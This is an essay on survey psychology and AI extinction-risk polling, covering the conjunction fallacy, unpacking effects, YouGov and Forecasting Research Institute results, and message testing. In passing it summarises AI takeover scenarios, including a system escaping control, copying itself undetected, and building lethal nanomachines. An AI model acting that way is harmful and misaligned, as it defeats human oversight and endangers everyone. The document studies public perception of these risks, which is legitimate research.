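Some psychologists think many of these answers were not errors. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors in this line of research do not violate probability theory. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, applied this argument to the Linda problem. Listeners assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. The description of Linda would be unnecessary if "probable" had its mathematical meaning, so readers infer that the word means something like "plausible" or "credible". In that sense, it is correct to call the feminist bank teller more probable.

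They tested this on 18 students in Munich, of whom 15 broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained the word "probability", as used in the problem, to an imaginary participant with limited German. Only seven of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. This supports the argument, but the sample was tiny. The students also gave their paraphrases after ranking the statements, so some may have chosen words to fit their rankings.

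Misreading cannot explain the whole effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students to choose a bet on Linda with a $10 prize, without using the word "probability", and 56% still bet on her being a feminist bank teller. That was well below the original 85%, which suggests that the word contributed to that result. In another experiment, 125 students bet real money on sequences of coloured die rolls, and 65% chose a sequence that could only appear if a shorter sequence on offer also appeared.

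The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters had no reason to interpret "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one statement. This kind of reading therefore doesn't explain their estimates, even if people do read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist".

A better defence of the forecasters is that the longer question reminded them of something useful. An analyst who reads about an invasion of Poland may remember a route to a diplomatic break that she had overlooked, and may reasonably raise her estimate. In that case, no individual forecaster contradicted herself, and the group with the shorter question estimated too low because its members overlooked that route. Similarly, the lower of two estimates of AI risk is not automatically the less biased one, because a detailed scenario can correct an omission as well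 as inflate an estimate.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer's argument also creates a problem for pollsters. They note that dictionaries list "credible" among the meanings of "likely". A respondent who calls a detailed account of an AI takeover "somewhat likely" may be saying that the plot holds together. In that case she has used the word correctly, and a newspaper that reports her answer as a probability has misinterpreted it.

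The two sides agree that one change of wording reduces the errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave the second group a higher percentage. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% of 117 students made this error. The share fell to 11% among 360 students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that asking about frequencies leaves only mathematical ways to read the question. Pollsters will find it hard to use this method for extinction, because there is no group of comparable cases to count.

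### Why a list raises estimates

A story breaks the conjunction rule by adding conditions. A list adds no conditions, so its effect needs a different explanation. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered one in *Support Theory*. In their theory, each description of an event has a certain amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. The judged probability of A compared with its alternative is

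P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A)).

Unpacking means replacing a general description with a list of the ways the event could happen, and it usually raises the support for the event. If extinction from AI has a support of 5 for a respondent and the alternative has a support of 95, her estimate is 5/100, or 5%. Suppose the pollster then names three paths: an engineered virus, a nuclear war that AI sets off, and a collapse of the food supply. If their supports are 3, 3 and 4, the total is 10 against the same 95, and her estimate rises to 10/105, or 9.5%. The estimate nearly doubles even though the original question already covered all three paths.

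The theory also predicts that unpacking the alternative lowers the estimate. If a pollster lists ways humanity might avoid extinction, such as a treaty, a technical solution or slow progress, and this raises the support for survival from 95 to 120, the estimate falls to 5/125, or 4%. A pollster can therefore move the estimate in either direction by listing real possibilities.

Subadditivity occurs when the probabilities people give to the parts of an event add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. Suppose that three groups of respondents each judge one path to extinction from AI, and answer 3% for the virus, 3% for the nuclear war and 4% for the food supply. These add up to 10%, but a fourth group that judges extinction from AI as a whole answers 5%. *Support Theory* found that the effect is stronger for probabilities than for frequencies, which fits the results of the health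 survey.

In the original theory, the support for a list equals the sum of the supports for its items. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this in 1997. In their version, a list has at least as much support as the general description and at most as much as its items have separately:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The list of three paths might then have a support of 7 instead of 10, which gives an estimate of 6.9%. So a pollster who asks about each path separately and adds up the answers will usually get a higher total than one who puts the whole list in a single question.

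In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how leaving out causes affects probability estimates. They showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons something might fail, for a car that would not start. Some people saw a tree with several main branches missing. These people should have added the full probability of the missing causes to the branch for all other problems, but they added only part of it. Even experienced mechanics did not fully notice what was missing. For the same reason, a respondent who has to divide the risk of extinction between nuclear war, pandemics and "other causes" will probably give AI too little.

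The clearest numbers come from a medical study, *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), in which 59 junior hospital physicians read the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Physicians with the short list assigned 50% to "none of the above", while those with the long list assigned a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above". The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one, although the patient's symptoms were the same.

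Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, leave hospital but die within a year, live for between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% rather than 100%. Physicians already know that a patient may live for five years, so Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that the physicians had paid more attention to the outcome named in the question and given it more weight than the others.

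The results don't seem to come from people simply overrating whatever a question asks about. The researchers tested this with 149 medical students. Half judged the probability that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts when there are only two possibilities. The results also can't come only from physicians treating the question as a hint, because those in Tel Aviv knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes.

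Lists can affect decisions as well as estimates. Among students who read a description of a woman with a fever and a headache, 20% recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did when it also mentioned four more serious possibilities. Listing AI dangers before a policy question could plausibly change support for the policy in the same way.

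### When detail lowers an estimate

Carroll found in 1978 that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he had people imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, both of which were easy to picture. They then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win.

Steven Sherman and colleagues showed in 1985 that the effect can reverse when an event is hard to imagine. They told some students about an invented disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and told others that it had symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague disorientation. Imagining the disease made the first group think they were more likely to catch it, while trying to imagine it made the second group think they were less likely to. The second group seem to have taken the difficulty of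 imagining the disease as evidence that they wouldn't catch it. A non-specialist might likewise give a lower estimate after reading a story in which an AI system "acquires resources through instrumental planning", but probably not after reading one in which it empties bank accounts.

The choice of examples also matters for lists. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that unpacking an event into atypical examples can lower its judged probability. People gave a lower probability to a death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to a death from disease. The longer description still covers cancer and heart disease, but it directs attention to weaker causes. This contradicts the first inequality above, so support theory is not right in every case. Brenner and Koehler had earlier examined a model in which each possibility within a description contributes separately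 to the support. In such a model, the estimate depends on which possibilities a list names as well as how many. A pollster who illustrates extinction from AI with a failure of air traffic control and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice should expect a lower estimate than if she had given no examples.

### Nine ways for humanity to end

YouGov's April 2023 poll asked the same people to judge extinction first without a stated cause and then by cause. Elsey and Moss compared this poll with their own. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 American adults three questions about AI. The last asked how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and it came after a question about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After comments from the media and on social media, YouGov changed the poll to avoid planting those fears or forcing people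 to accept that AI could end humanity.

The new version went to 1,000 adult citizens. It left out a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the questions on extinction. Respondents first said how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and how concerned they were about this, whatever the cause. They then answered questions about AI and eight other causes. For AI, they said how likely it was to end humanity, and only those who did not call this impossible also said how much it concerned them.

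| Possible end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Any cause | 43% |
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| An asteroid | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

The figure for AI was 46% in both polls, so the changes made little difference in total. But YouGov made them all at once, and one may have raised concern while another lowered it.

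YouGov noticed that several causes worried more people than extinction in general did, and called this an example of the conjunction fallacy. The pattern fits the fallacy's structure, because extinction caused by AI is one kind of extinction. But the evidence for AI is weak, because concern about AI was only three points higher than concern about extinction in general, in a poll with a margin of error of about three points. The gap almost disappears in the age groups YouGov describes. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI and 62% about extinction in general, and among people aged 65 and over the figures were 30% and 29%. For nuclear weapons the gap is 23 points, which is far too large to be chance.

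Another YouGov figure shows an even larger gap. Only 17% of respondents were concerned about none of the nine causes, so about 83% were concerned about at least one. Since 43% had said they were concerned about extinction in general, at least 40% of respondents were concerned about a specific cause of extinction but had not said they were concerned about extinction in general.

The conjunction fallacy, however, is an error about probability, and YouGov measured concern. The extension rule would still apply if people took concern to mean the probability of an outcome multiplied by its badness, because extinction is equally final whatever causes it. But they don't seem to have answered that way. More people thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity than thought so of AI (62% against 44%), yet fewer were concerned about an act of God. A person may also, without making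 a logical error, find nuclear war more upsetting than extinction in general because it would be violent and somebody could have prevented it.

The same poll did ask about likelihood, but its questions didn't all cover the same period. Seventy percent of respondents thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, whereas only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next 1,000 years from any cause. The question about nuclear weapons had no deadline, so someone who expects a nuclear war to end humanity after those 1,000 years could consistently give both answers. Few people can have had that in mind, and a real inconsistency is the more natural explanation, but 19% were unsure about the next 1,000 years and the totals cannot settle the matter. "Unpacking" would describe the result better than "conjunction fallacy", because the general question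 came before any cause was mentioned, when many respondents may not have been thinking of nuclear war, and the later questions brought it to mind.

YouGov also ran a split-sample experiment on support for a six-month pause. A bare question got 57% support, a version that cited technology leaders and their fears got 61%, and one that added the critics' arguments got 60%. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but with about 330 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of six or seven points.

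Two surveys from 2026 allow a similar comparison between a broad cause and a narrow one. In February and March, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. About a month later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens the same question about AI, and 45% were. AI is a technology, so if people answered by probability, the broader question should have drawn at least as much concern. The four-point difference is in the same direction as in 2023, but it is within the combined margin of error of about five points. The surveys also had different samples, and the AI question came after many others about AI, including a long list of its possible harms, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

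### Bare category, list or story

A pollster who wants a figure to quote as the public's probability of extinction from AI should ask about it without giving examples, since any example will favour some possibilities over others. Some respondents will then answer close to zero only because they can't think of a way it could happen. She can find out how much this matters by giving a random half of the sample a list of ways extinction could happen. If the estimate is 5% without the list and 9% with it, she should publish both, because the experiment can't show which is nearer the truth.

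A list is more useful when respondents need help to think the question through, for example before a citizens' panel makes recommendations. It should name paths that people can picture, end with a catch-all, and give the reasons for expecting survival as much room as the reasons for expecting extinction:

> AI might cause human extinction by helping someone make a deadly virus, by setting off a nuclear war, or in some other way. It might not, for example because developers learn to control it, because governments restrict it, or because it never becomes powerful enough. What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 31 December 2100?

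Giving three reasons on each side does not guarantee a neutral question, because one reason may be much more persuasive than the rest. The answers from the half of the sample given the bare question also provide a check on this. To compare AI with other dangers, a survey can follow Redelmeier and colleagues' advice to physicians and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For example, it could pair "AI" with "nuclear war", and "a virus designed by an AI system" with "a nuclear war over Taiwan".

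A detailed story is useful when the question is about that story, such as when a health ministry wants to know how seriously people take engineered viruses. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can also stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but cautioned against using them as the main way to estimate a probability. Logically, extinction from AI must be at least as likely as the virus story, but pollsters can't rely on respondents' estimates to follow this rule. Someone who gives the story 8% might have given extinction from AI 3% if she had seen only the bare question. Surveys should therefore ask about extinction from AI separately, before presenting the story, because respondents who find the story absurd may otherwise dismiss the whole risk.

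## When emphasis on one scenario leads people to dismiss the risk

Several writers on AI believe absurd stories have already led many people to reject AI risk altogether. Nielsen (2025) writes in *ASI existential risk* that many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk because they find it implausible that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans) would escape control. He thinks the main danger is the power such systems would give their users, such as a doomsday cult that wants a virus.

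The essay *Set Sail For Fail?* makes a similar complaint about "sci-fi" elements. One example is a scenario the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched in 2022. In it, an AI system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a microscopic factory that builds tiny machines, which spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone. A reader who finds this preposterous may stop reading before she learns about any other danger.

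The claim is that people who hear about AI risk through one scenario (killer robots, nanotechnology, a sudden takeover) and find it absurd will give a lower probability to an AI catastrophe by any path than they would have otherwise. A low estimate alone doesn't show this effect, because someone who laughs at the nanotechnology scenario and puts the total risk at zero may have put it at zero before she heard of it. Neither essay offers data on this, and Nielsen was mainly writing about disagreement among well-informed people, not the public.

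### What ruling out one story should do to the estimate

Suppose a listener puts the total risk of extinction from AI at 10%, and the nanotechnology story accounts for 1 of those 10 percentage points. She then becomes certain that the story is impossible. Nine points of risk remain, out of the 99 points that cover everything that can still happen:

P(extinction | not the story) = (0.10 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.091, or 9.1%.

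Her estimate should therefore fall by less than one point. If the story had accounted for 5 of the 10 points, her estimate would fall to 5.3%, and if it had accounted for 9, to 1.1%. Rejecting the whole risk along with the story makes sense only for someone who thinks there are hardly any other paths.

Listeners may, however, object to something that many paths have in common. Suppose the 10 points consist of 1 for nanotechnology, 5 for other ways AI systems might act by themselves, and 4 for people who use AI to kill. A listener who only doubts the nanotechnology should remove 1 point, which leaves 9/99, or 9.1%. One who thinks AI systems will never act against their makers should remove 6 points, which leaves 4/94, or 4.3%. One who thinks AI will never be capable enough to endanger anybody can consistently answer zero. All three might call the story nonsense, so a pollster has to ask which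 part they find absurd to find out whether they have made an error.

Yudkowsky described the opposite error in his 2007 essay *Burdensome Details*. He had met someone captivated by the theory that universes replicate because advanced civilizations manufacture black holes. The man had treated support for the claim that universes replicate as support for the whole theory. Yudkowsky's remedy was to consider each detail separately and ask how anybody knows it. The same habit would protect a listener who is inclined to dismiss the risk, because she would notice that her objection to tiny machines doesn't apply to the rest of the scenario.

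### The reasons people give

After its June 2023 poll on the one-sentence statement about extinction, Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new online sample of 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. Its researchers then assigned themes to the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed. One explanation could have several themes.

| Reason for disagreeing with the statement | Share of those who disagreed |
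|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only about ten people mentioned science fiction, far fewer than *Set Sail For Fail?* would suggest. But the statement described no scenario, so it contained no tiny machines for people to ridicule. It also compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which made it easy to reply that other problems matter more. Some of those who simply denied that AI would cause extinction may also have been thinking of film robots without mentioning them.

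The researchers caution that people often don't know why they hold an opinion, so the reasons they state may be rationalisations they thought of afterwards. Someone who writes that AI is under human control might still disagree after an expert convinced her that it isn't. The table is therefore better evidence of which objections come to mind than of which ones cause people to disagree.

### Why doubt might spread from the story to the risk

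People may judge the overall risk by the one scenario they have in mind. Someone who has just read about nanotechnology, for example, may estimate the probability of extinction from AI by considering only that path. The fault-tree study and the experiments with atypical examples both support this indirectly. But people who saw the pruned fault tree still gave some weight to the missing causes, which suggests that an absurd scenario should lower an estimate without taking it to zero, and that reminding people of other paths should partly reverse the drop.

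Listeners can also dismiss a scenario because it resembles a science fiction film, which they take as a sign that somebody made it up. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that films such as *The Terminator* help audiences imagine a loss of control but also leave them with the impression that it belongs with superhero villains. By the availability heuristic, a familiar film should make a catastrophe seem more likely, but associating the catastrophe with fiction should make it seem less likely. Both effects are plausible, and nobody can tell from the psychology alone which is larger.

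Distrust of the messenger can lower an estimate without any error in reasoning. Suppose a listener has no view of her own and thinks a campaigner is as likely to be a reliable guide as an unreliable one. She would put the risk at 15% if he is reliable and 1% if he isn't, so she starts at 8%. He then tells the nanotechnology story. If she thinks that one in ten reliable guides would tell such a story, and four in ten unreliable ones, the chance that he is reliable falls to

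(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2,

and her estimate falls to 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 1% = 3.8%. She has more than halved it, although she knows that one false story doesn't rule out the others. Most non-specialists have to rely on other people's judgement about AI, so this may be the most important mechanism of all. It is also among the least studied.

In Rethink Priorities' surveys, women were more inclined than men to expect harm from AI and more supportive of a pause and of regulation. This gives little support to the suspicion some people have that the public discounts warnings about AI because the best-known messengers are men from the technology world. If that were so, women might be expected to take the warnings less seriously, since they come from people unlike themselves. However, the surveys compared audiences, and to test the effect of messengers, a researcher would have to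 attribute the same story to different speakers.

Trippenbach and colleagues put more weight on avoidance of thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their own death protect themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and playing down or ignoring the message. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat described something like this when he interviewed the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may doom humanity within a few years. He had spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts about the future, and then his job and his children helped him set them aside. He did not say he had stopped believing the scenario, and a person who avoids a thought may still give a pollster the same probability as before.

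The paper's own examples also count against this mechanism. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches about AI and suicide rose sharply in August 2025, after news of the death of a 16-year-old in California, and they cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public. Both drew public interest despite concerning death. They attribute the film's success to people having seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembering the Second World War. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes familiarity the deciding factor. Avoidance of death should also affect every story in which everyone dies, including plausible ones, so it does little to explain why an absurd story in particular would make people dismiss the risk.

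Psychological distance is the sense that an event is remote in time or from a person's own life. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and point out that nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. This explanation fits the 21.6% who told Rethink Priorities that AI is not yet a threat. It also fits the many voters in the poll by *The Argument* who thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top issues, though those voters hadn't dismissed the risk. Distance seems to explain inaction better than it explains low probability estimates.

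A related mechanism could affect probability estimates more directly. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, and Trippenbach and colleagues think this makes fast scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Someone who extends the first year's increase in a straight line expects only a 22-fold rise over three years, so a story in which AI suddenly overtakes its makers will seem contrived to her. This would be a reason to reject a sudden takeover, but not a slow one.

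### A test of which messages move people

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on the public. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on the risks of AI. One co-author works for Blue State, a communications agency, and the other for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want public pressure for regulation, and they recommend building it around everyday harms. They therefore had an interest in the result, although that doesn't make it wrong.

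On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States, surveyed through online panels, compared 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The survey was designed to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey.

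Jobs was the strongest theme, followed by children. The three messages about children also scored most consistently. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. In the detailed results, existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary describes it as the weakest theme in every group.

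This method, called maximum difference scaling, only compares messages with one another. In each question, people pick the best and worst of four messages, even if all four would make them sign a petition or none would. A low score therefore doesn't show that a message fails, let alone that it backfires. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can also lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health, which included a very low-scoring message about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero, which means people picked its messages as best and worst equally often. Three other messages about extinction might also have scored differently from the ones tested.

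Above all, the test measured the messages' potential to mobilise people, not how probable people thought the risks were. Someone who puts extinction at 30% may still choose the message about jobs because they think a petition could save jobs but couldn't stop a superintelligence. Someone else may put extinction at 1% and choose the message about extinction because the stakes are so high. The test didn't collect probability estimates, so it can't show whether the messages about existential risk made anyone think the risk was smaller. It does give campaigners who want signatures some reason to prefer messages about jobs and children, although calling a message compelling is easier than acting on it.

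### One story, many paths or everyday harms

The *AI 2027* team defends detailed stories. Scott Alexander, a co-author, hoped in *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario would either make the group's short timeline feel plausible or at least get people to say specifically why they disagree. An objection such as "a company would notice before its system copied itself" names a step that both sides can examine, unlike "AI won't kill us." This partly answers the worry that emphasizing one scenario leads people to dismiss the risk, because a reader who argues about individual steps can discover that she objects to only one of them.

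Writing a scenario can also reveal possibilities that abstract argument misses. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, described an example to the journalist Jasmine Sun in the interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. In one of the war games his team played while writing, somebody suggested that advanced AI systems might design a working lie detector. Rival governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty, which would make new treaties possible. But the president in the game also used the device to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, similarly argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help.

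These benefits go mainly to people who write scenarios or study them closely, while a poll respondent just reads a paragraph and gives a number. Kokotajlo accepts that the exact events in *AI 2027* are extremely unlikely, and he wants more scenarios so that readers see a branching tree of futures. His team ran a contest to encourage them but received only about 15 entries, most of them poor. If few people can write good scenarios, the public will probably keep hearing about only a few paths.

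Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the argument for AI risk should not depend on a single scenario. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story, but on a page of its online supplement, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that every detail is another chance for the story to be wrong, and that their case depends on the general arguments that come before it. They add that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing, because readers would see many routes to the same end. Another page of the supplement, *Resources for Part II*, warns readers against fixating on one narrative, since an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it.

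The mathematics supports them. A short entry on the Alignment Forum, *burdensome details*, notes that a theory can sum over every detail about which it makes no claim. If the paths don't overlap,

P(extinction) = P(path 1) + P(path 2) + P(path 3) + …,

and the sum includes paths that nobody has thought of. A critic who disproves one path removes one term.

Readers had told Soares that catastrophe seemed to need a long chain of unlikely events. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022), he replied that survival needs such a chain, because researchers must solve the technical problems in time, companies must use the solutions, and governments must not get in the way. If survival took five such successes at 60% each, it would be as improbable as the five-step virus story. Soares conceded that a world competent enough for one success is more likely to manage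 the rest, so survival would be more likely than this calculation implies. A commenter, titotal, objected that he had left out the premise that an early rogue AI system would inevitably defeat humanity. Someone who rejects that premise has a reason to doubt many paths to catastrophe at once.

Leaving the path to catastrophe unspecified also has a psychological drawback, because it gives people no story by which to judge the event. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recognise this, since they wrote a story anyway and say that a vivid path makes the danger feel more real to some people.

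*Set Sail For Fail?* proposes, as a compromise, telling a story with as few disputed assumptions as possible. Its scenarios leave out nanotechnology, rapidly self-improving AI, and superhuman persuasion. The AI system has only fast reactions, a vast and perfect memory, and better strategic planning than any human. Readers can accept these abilities more easily, but the stories cover fewer of the ways AI might be dangerous. This looks like the best of the proposals for a sceptical audience, but only because it avoids obvious objections. No experiment has compared its effect on probability estimates with that of a wilder story.

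Trippenbach and colleagues propose starting with harms that people already recognise. They argue that anger about job losses or chatbots that harm children can lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophes. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually became one agenda. They admit the process could stall at something superficial, such as age limits for chatbots. Their proposal could be the best way to win regulation even if stories about extinction never lowered anyone's estimate of the risk, and it could help reduce the risk without changing people's estimates.

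They also argue that three years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement, and that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low up to September 2025. This is weak evidence that the warnings failed. Nobody knows how many people would have searched without them, and search figures don't show whether people think extinction is impossible or think it's likely but don't want to read about it.

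Another worry is that dominant stories crowd out others. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 researchers from several disciplines in the summer of 2020. Many thought films and technology companies had filled the public's imagination with killer robots and miracle cures. The interviewees cited *The Terminator* most often as an example of influential science fiction. One said superintelligence is easy to discuss because it comes with vivid thought experiments, but that it may not be the greatest risk. The interviewees wanted more stories about what AI does in everyday life and what people hope for from it.

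As Chubb and colleagues acknowledge, the interviews record only what experts believed about the public. They also took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when several interviewees considered human-level AI a subject for fiction. Crowding out is also a different process from dismissal, and to some extent its opposite. A story crowds out other concerns when people give it too much attention, whereas dismissal begins when they refuse to take it seriously. The same story could have both effects on different people, but a critic who claims this should say which people are affected in each way. In experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no sign that news headlines about existential risk made people less worried about immediate harms.

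Emphasis on one scenario can also mislead people who believe it. The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one danger may increase another. Restricting the most capable AI models to governments and trusted companies would make it harder for terrorists to misuse them, but it would also concentrate power in a few hands. A voter who has only heard about engineered viruses may support the restriction without recognizing this second danger, even if her estimate of the total risk is sensible.

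### The experiment that would settle it

A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned non-specialists to different paths to an AI catastrophe and then asked them for the probability of a catastrophe by any path. Surveys that ask about many AI risks in turn show which harms people consider likely, but they can't show whether reading about one path changes the estimate for all paths together. For example, at item 18 of the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents use a slider from 0% to 100% to estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, and then say how great the impact would be.

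The claim that emphasizing one scenario leads people to dismiss AI risk is a hypothesis. Experiments on other subjects suggest that a story could either lower or raise people's probability estimates, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI stories about nanotechnology or killer robots.

To test whether an absurd-sounding scenario leads people to dismiss the risk, a researcher could compare four groups of 1,000 people. One group would read no story, and the other three would each read one story, about tiny machines, killer robots or an engineered virus. All four would then estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by any route by the end of 2100. If the effect exists, estimates should be lower after whichever stories most people find absurd than after no story. If estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference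 between two groups would be about 2.2 points.

She should compare whole groups, not just the readers who called the tiny machines absurd. Those readers probably include most of the people who would have answered zero anyway, so their low estimates would seem to confirm the claim even if the story had no effect. She should also compare the share of zeros, because the mean might hardly move if the story made some people more afraid and led others to answer zero.

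A second question could help identify why people dismiss the risk. After the nanotechnology group gave their first answer, a random half would read that this scenario is only one of many ways AI might cause extinction, and then everyone in the group would estimate the total risk again. If people had judged the total risk by that one scenario, the reminder should raise their estimates. If they had stopped trusting the person who described the scenario, the reminder should have little effect, and the researcher would need a different speaker.

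## Choosing the scale on which people answer

The question about extinction by 2100 ended with a blank and a percentage sign. A pollster could instead offer "1 in ____", a row of phrases or a slider. By description invariance, the estimates should stay the same, because the event does. In the largest difference reported so far, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, 750,000 times lower.

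### The same people, two answers

Both figures come from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute attached to a forecasting tournament it held in 2022. In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity and hardly changed each other's minds (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The specialists' median estimate of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The median for the public sample of 912 college graduates was 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for specialists, 0.38% for superforecasters and 2% for the public.

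The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. In a comment on Morris's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023), Vasco Grilo pointed out that this would require losing 99.99994% of the population. He suspected that many forecasters were instead estimating the chance of losing 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive.

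The institute then surveyed its public sample again with a different answer format. Respondents first read ten examples of known probabilities, including a tossed coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 1 in 15 million from any cause and 1 in 30 million from AI, the latter being a third of the newborn's chance of becoming president.

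The ratio between the two risks changed little. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. A ratio of medians is weak evidence about individuals, but it suggests that people's view of how AI compares with other dangers may stay about the same even when a change of scale greatly changes their absolute estimates.

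### Odds, examples or a second chance

The follow-up survey doesn't establish that people give lower estimates in odds than in percentages, because the institute also added the examples when it changed the format.

The examples may have served as anchors, numbers that pull answers towards them. In a 1974 demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel was obviously irrelevant. One explanation is that people start from the number and adjust too little; another is that the number brings to mind facts that fit it. Respondents who have just read about lightning and presidents have even more reason to be influenced, because they can reasonably assume that the researchers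 chose these examples to show the relevant range.

The respondents who chose the lowest number on whatever list they saw were clearly influenced by the examples, but the odds format could also have lowered estimates. One commenter on the institute's announcement argued that people see odds used mainly for rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for events like elections, whose chances mostly lie between 5% and 95%. To him, a 0.1% chance of extinction felt low and a 1 in 1,000 chance felt high, though they are equal. If he is right, someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" would choose very different numbers on the two scales.

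The respondents were also answering for the second time. If the same researchers show someone who said 5% a list of rare events and ask again, she may conclude that her first answer was too high. The percentage answers may also have been anchored, because tournament participants read background material that included any earlier expert estimates. If the public sample saw the same material, both of its medians were subject to outside influence.

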